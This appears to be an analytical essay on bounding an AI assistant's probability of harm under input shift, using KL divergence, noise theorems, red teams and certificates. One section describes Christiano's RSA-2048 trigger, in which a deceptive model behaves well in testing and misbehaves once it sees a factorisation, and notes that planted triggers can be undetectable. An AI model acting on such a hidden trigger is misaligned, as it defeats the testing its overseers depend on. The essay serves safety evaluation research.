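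Analysts often measure a shift by an average instead of a maximum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $D'$ from $D$ is

$$K = \sum_x D'(x)\,\ln\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the distribution of inputs met in use from the fitted distribution is the average, over inputs met in use, of the logarithm of each input's probability in use divided by its probability under the fitted distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

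To see what $K$ implies about harm, write $q$ for $D'(E)$, the new probability of harm, and record only whether each input is harmful. Throwing away the other details can't increase the divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality, so

$$K \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The right side equals

$$q\ln\frac{1}{p} \;+\; (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p} \;+\; \big[q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\big].$$

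The middle term is never negative, and the bracket is never below $-\ln 2$, its value at $q = 1/2$. Therefore $K \ge q\ln(1/p) - \ln 2$, which rearranges to

$$q \;\le\; \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

(Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the same two steps in the other direction, to show that the probability of a rare event can't be too small.)

If the guaranteed bound on $D$ is $p = 10^{-9}$, then $\ln(1/p)$ is 20.7. With $K = 1$, the resulting bound is $1.69/20.7$, which is about 0.08, or one in twelve.

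The simplified formula loses some accuracy, especially for small $K$. Solving the inequality before the simplification gives the exact worst case:

| Divergence $K$ | Simple formula | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 27% |

For each row, some distribution attains the exact worst case. It multiplies the probability of every harmful input by one constant and that of every harmless input by another. So at $K = 1$ there is a $D'$ on which the assistant causes harm 5.9% of the time.

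Even a moderate shift can produce a divergence of 1. If users send only certain types of request, and those types make up 37% of $D$, then $K$ is 1. No input is more than 2.7 times as likely as under $D$, so the bound based on $M$ is $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$. But an analyst who knows only that $K = 1$ can't rule out a probability of 5.9%.

Lowering $p$ hardly lowers the bound. If the owners made the assistant a billion times safer on $D$, with $p = 10^{-18}$, the bound at $K = 1$ would only fall from 8% to 4%. To reduce it to one in a billion, they would need $p$ below about $10^{-735{,}000{,}000}$. Serious changes can also occur even when the divergence is very small. A divergence of only 0.000006 is enough to raise the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million.

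The owners also need a way to learn about $D'$. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, acknowledges that developers usually know real input distributions only through examples, and that the center has spent very little time on this problem. It argues that learning about inputs from samples is acceptable because nothing has shaped the data to fool us, whereas training may have shaped a model's weights to do so.

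That seems right for measuring how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. It does not hold for attackers, who choose their messages to cause failures. A log of a million messages would probably be too small to detect that a particular prompt's probability had risen from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, even though $M$ would then be at least 10,000.

### Failures close to noisy images

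For images with random noise, a theorem connects the probability of failure to the distance of the nearest failure. Take an image $x_0$ that a classifier gets right, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Let $\mu$, which is below one half, be the probability that the classifier gets the noisy image wrong. Ford and colleagues show that at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of

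$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of a failure, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\mu = 10^{-9}$, this distance is about $6\sigma$.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. When we enlarge a set of images by adding everything within some distance of it, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability of all sets that start with the same probability. A half-space of failures with probability $10^{-9}$ begins $6\sigma$ away from $x_0$. Enlarging it by $6\sigma$ moves its boundary to $x_0$, so it then contains half of the noisy images. Any other set of failures with the same initial probability contains at least half of them after the same enlargement.

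Six $\sigma$ is short compared with the distance the noise typically moves an image, which is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ pixel values. That distance is about $55\sigma$ for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values, and about $390\sigma$ for the larger ImageNet photographs that Ford and colleagues used. So even with a failure rate of one in a billion, a typical noisy photograph is much closer to a failure than to the original, by a factor of about 9 for CIFAR-10 and about 65 for ImageNet. The theorem holds for any classifier. To keep most noisy images more than $20\sigma$ from any failure, the failure probability would have to be below $3 \times 10^{-89}$.

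However, the theorem applies only to the noisy images, not to $x_0$ itself. A CIFAR-10 classifier might fail only on images more than $59.7\sigma$ from $x_0$, a distance the noise exceeds about once in a billion times. A typical noisy image is $55\sigma$ from $x_0$ and so about $4\sigma$ from a failure, as the theorem requires. But $x_0$ is $59.7\sigma$ from the nearest failure, so no slight change to it would fool the classifier.

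If the classifier is linear, the failures form a half-space, and the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest one is exactly $6\sigma$. Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether they behave similarly. For each test image, the researchers found the amount of noise that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the error nearest the original. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images. In one example, the classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The predicted distance to the nearest such mistake was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while the noise typically moved the photograph by 31.4.

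This is good evidence that ordinary errors in noise and deliberately constructed errors have a common source. But it concerns error rates around 1%, and there are exceptions, such as a network for handwritten digits that became more resistant to small deliberate changes without improving on noise. We have no theorem for the original image at a failure rate of one in a billion, so we can only extrapolate from this pattern.

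Text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise, but McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar result if the $n$ tokens of an input are independent. Let $f(x)$ be the smallest number of tokens we must replace in $x$ to reach a failure. Changing one token changes $f$ by at most 1, and $f$ is zero with probability $p$. The inequality for the lower tail then gives $p \le \exp\{-2(\mathbb{E}f)^2/n\}$, and therefore

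$$\mathbb{E}f \le \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{p}}.$$

For 100 tokens and $p = 10^{-9}$, a random input is on average at most 32 replacements away from a failure. For 1,000 tokens, the limit is 102 replacements, or about a tenth of the message. As with images, these limits apply to the average over random inputs, not to any particular prompt. Changing a third of a message usually changes its meaning, so the result is less alarming than the one for images.

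### A trigger that no test distribution contains

Paul Christiano's thought experiment about RSA-2048 describes the extreme case of an input that testing misses. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and its designers chose it to be infeasible to factor. In the version quoted in a comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a model behaves well until it receives the solution to a puzzle, such as the factors of this number, and badly from then on. The model doesn't need to contain the factors in advance, because it can check them by multiplying them together.

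Suppose the testers suspect this and fill their prompts with random 1,024-bit numbers. The chance that one of these numbers is a factor of RSA-2048 is about $10^{-308}$. A perfect estimator would return this probability, and the owners would release the model because $10^{-308}$ is far below any limit they might set. If someone later factors RSA-2048 and the result reaches the model, the model will certainly misbehave. The estimate would be useless for predicting this, even though it was correct for $D$. Training against the estimate would not help much either, because almost any other influence on training would outweigh such a small signal.

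ARC responds that the distribution need not be one anybody can sample from. The testers could define $D$ as the pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048, and the probability of harm on that distribution is 1. Hilton makes the same suggestion for inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, which are easy to describe but infeasible to find. The estimator would have to work from the definition, without any examples. ARC lists the need for such flexible distributions among the scheme's technical issues.

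Someone would also have to think of RSA-2048 as a possible trigger. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a deceptive model might choose a different puzzle, or wait for an event that it predicts and the testers don't. The center hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does, but has no method for this yet.

Examining the weights may not be enough, because theorists have shown that some planted triggers cannot be detected efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. The Alignment Research Center accepts that no analysis of the finished weights would work on a sufficiently well-disguised network, and it plans to watch the training process instead. Watching training would not help a developer who receives a finished model from someone else.

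*Where did D go* compares the problem with ordinary software. Many programmers would object to a command that deletes a computer's files even if the program can't currently reach it, since a later change might make it reachable. For neural networks, this means finding and removing the harmful mechanism, however unlikely its trigger is on $D$. I think this is the right response to the RSA-2048 case, where the problem is the mechanism itself and its probability on $D$ doesn't matter. But if the mechanism never operates during training, ordinary fine-tuning can't target it, so someone would have to find it in the weights.

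### Wider distributions and red teams

The simplest way to cover more inputs is to widen $D$. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs, and notes that the limiting case is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. But nearly all uniformly random strings of tokens are gibberish. The failures they reveal may differ from those that occur in use, and a realistic failure has such a tiny probability under the uniform distribution that a bound on the total probability of failure can't rule it out.

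Mixing requests from a wider distribution into $D$ is a compromise that barely loosens the bound on ordinary requests. If $D$ consists of 99% ordinary requests and 1% wider ones, a bound of $p$ on the mixture implies a bound of about $1.01p$ on the ordinary requests and $100p$ on the wider ones.

Experiments with images suggest that widening the training distribution improves accuracy on some kinds of images and reduces it on others. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs, its average accuracy on a set of distorted images rose from 45% to 53%. But its accuracy fell from 60% to 54% on images with artificial fog, and from 45% to 39% on images with altered contrast. Classifiers trained on noisy images can also still make errors on new ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy images it trained on, but 77.5% on new images with the same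 kind of noise.

An audience member at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training has this problem, because someone has to come up with plausible situations. An estimator makes the task easier, since the situation only has to occur somewhere in the distribution. For example, to convince a model that the year is 2032, testers could randomise the president's name and other unpredictable details in a document. If ten details each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of looking right, a fully convincing document has a probability of $10^{-20}$. Random sampling would almost never produce one, but an accurate estimator could in principle detect the danger.

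A red team can also provide a wide distribution, with its procedure for writing inputs treated as $D$. The team might use other AI systems to modify ordinary requests, which should produce more realistic inputs than noise does. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most $10^{-9}$, someone who uses the same procedure a million times has at most a 0.1% chance of any success, by the union bound.

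This bound does not cover an attacker who uses a different method, learns from failed attempts or has more computing power. It covers only the search for a harmful input. Once an attacker has found one and shared it, others can send it without searching, and the probability of harm per message no longer depends on how hard it was to find.

### Bounds over a family of distributions

The owners can bound the highest probability of harm over a family of distributions instead of choosing one $D$. The bounds for a given $M$ or $K$ do this for the family of every $D'$ within that limit. Owhadi and colleagues' best possible bounds also work this way, because their scenarios include different input distributions.

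A measure between $M$ and $K$ gives a more useful bound than the divergence does. Let $w(x) = D'(x)/D(x)$ be the factor by which each input becomes more likely, and let $V$ be the average of $w^2$ over $D$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$D'(E) = \mathbb{E}_D[\,w\,\mathbf{1}_E\,] \le \sqrt{V p},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E$ is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 otherwise. With $V = 100$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the bound is about 0.03%. That is much better than 8%, but still more than 300,000 times higher than $p$.

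Another practical family consists of all mixtures of known types of use. If the owners prove that harm has a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ on chemistry questions, on computer code, and on each of the other types separately, the same bound holds for any mixture of them, so the owners no longer have to predict how many users will ask about chemistry. But they need a separate bound for each type, and if they rely on testing, a thousand types require three trillion trials without harm.

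These bounds are valid for every distribution in the family, so they are guaranteed to hold for $D'$ only if the family includes it. A family that includes all attackers includes the distributions that put all their probability on a single input. The highest probability of harm in that family is 1 if any harmful input exists and 0 if none does. To get a bound below 1, the owners therefore have to prove that no accepted input is harmful.

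### Certificates for every nearby input

A more modest goal is to prove that no input close to a given one causes a failure. Randomised smoothing does this for images, but it requires changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the original classifier's most common answer.

Suppose the original classifier gives answer A on a proportion $a$ of noisy copies of an image, where $a$ is more than half. If we move the image by a distance $r$, the proportion can fall, but never below

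$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

A half-space is again the worst case. This value stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(a)$, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every image within that radius, including images that an attacker has chosen. (In practice, it takes its votes from a finite sample, so there is also a small chance of a sampling error.)

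The radius grows slowly with the amount of testing. If 59 noisy copies all get the answer A, we can be 95% confident in a radius of $1.6\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the radius is $4\sigma$, and with three billion it is $6\sigma$. More noise enlarges the radius but makes the original classifier less accurate.

This approach leaves most of the danger uncovered when applied to language models. A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so a certificate has to be defined by the number of tokens replaced instead of by a distance. With a vocabulary of 48,000, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 4.8 million neighbours that differ in one token, and a developer could run the model on all of them. About 11 trillion differ in two tokens, which is too many to check individually. Replacing a single word can also turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so the right answer may change within the certified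 region. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any prompt the developer has certified.

Verifiers that work from the weights can cover every input in a region without sampling. However, the complete proofs described earlier handled at most nine inputs, and none concerned a language model. Zhou and colleagues computed certificates for language models that covered at least 90% of random harmless changes to a prompt, so an attacker could still find one of the others.

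Failing to find errors in a system doesn't certify that it is safe. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for image classifiers that had seemed to resist deliberate changes to images, but had only made errors harder for the standard search to find. None improved accuracy on images with random noise, which a simple test would have revealed. Measuring the failure rate on one distribution can therefore expose a false claim of safety, although a low rate doesn't prove that a system is safe.

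The owners of the engineering assistant do have one way to prove that harm is absent, which is to accept fewer inputs. If users could only fill in a form with three menus of 1,000 options each, there would be a billion possible requests, and the owners could run a deterministic version of the assistant on every one and check the results with their detector. But they wanted an assistant that could help with all sorts of projects, and this form would rule out most of them.
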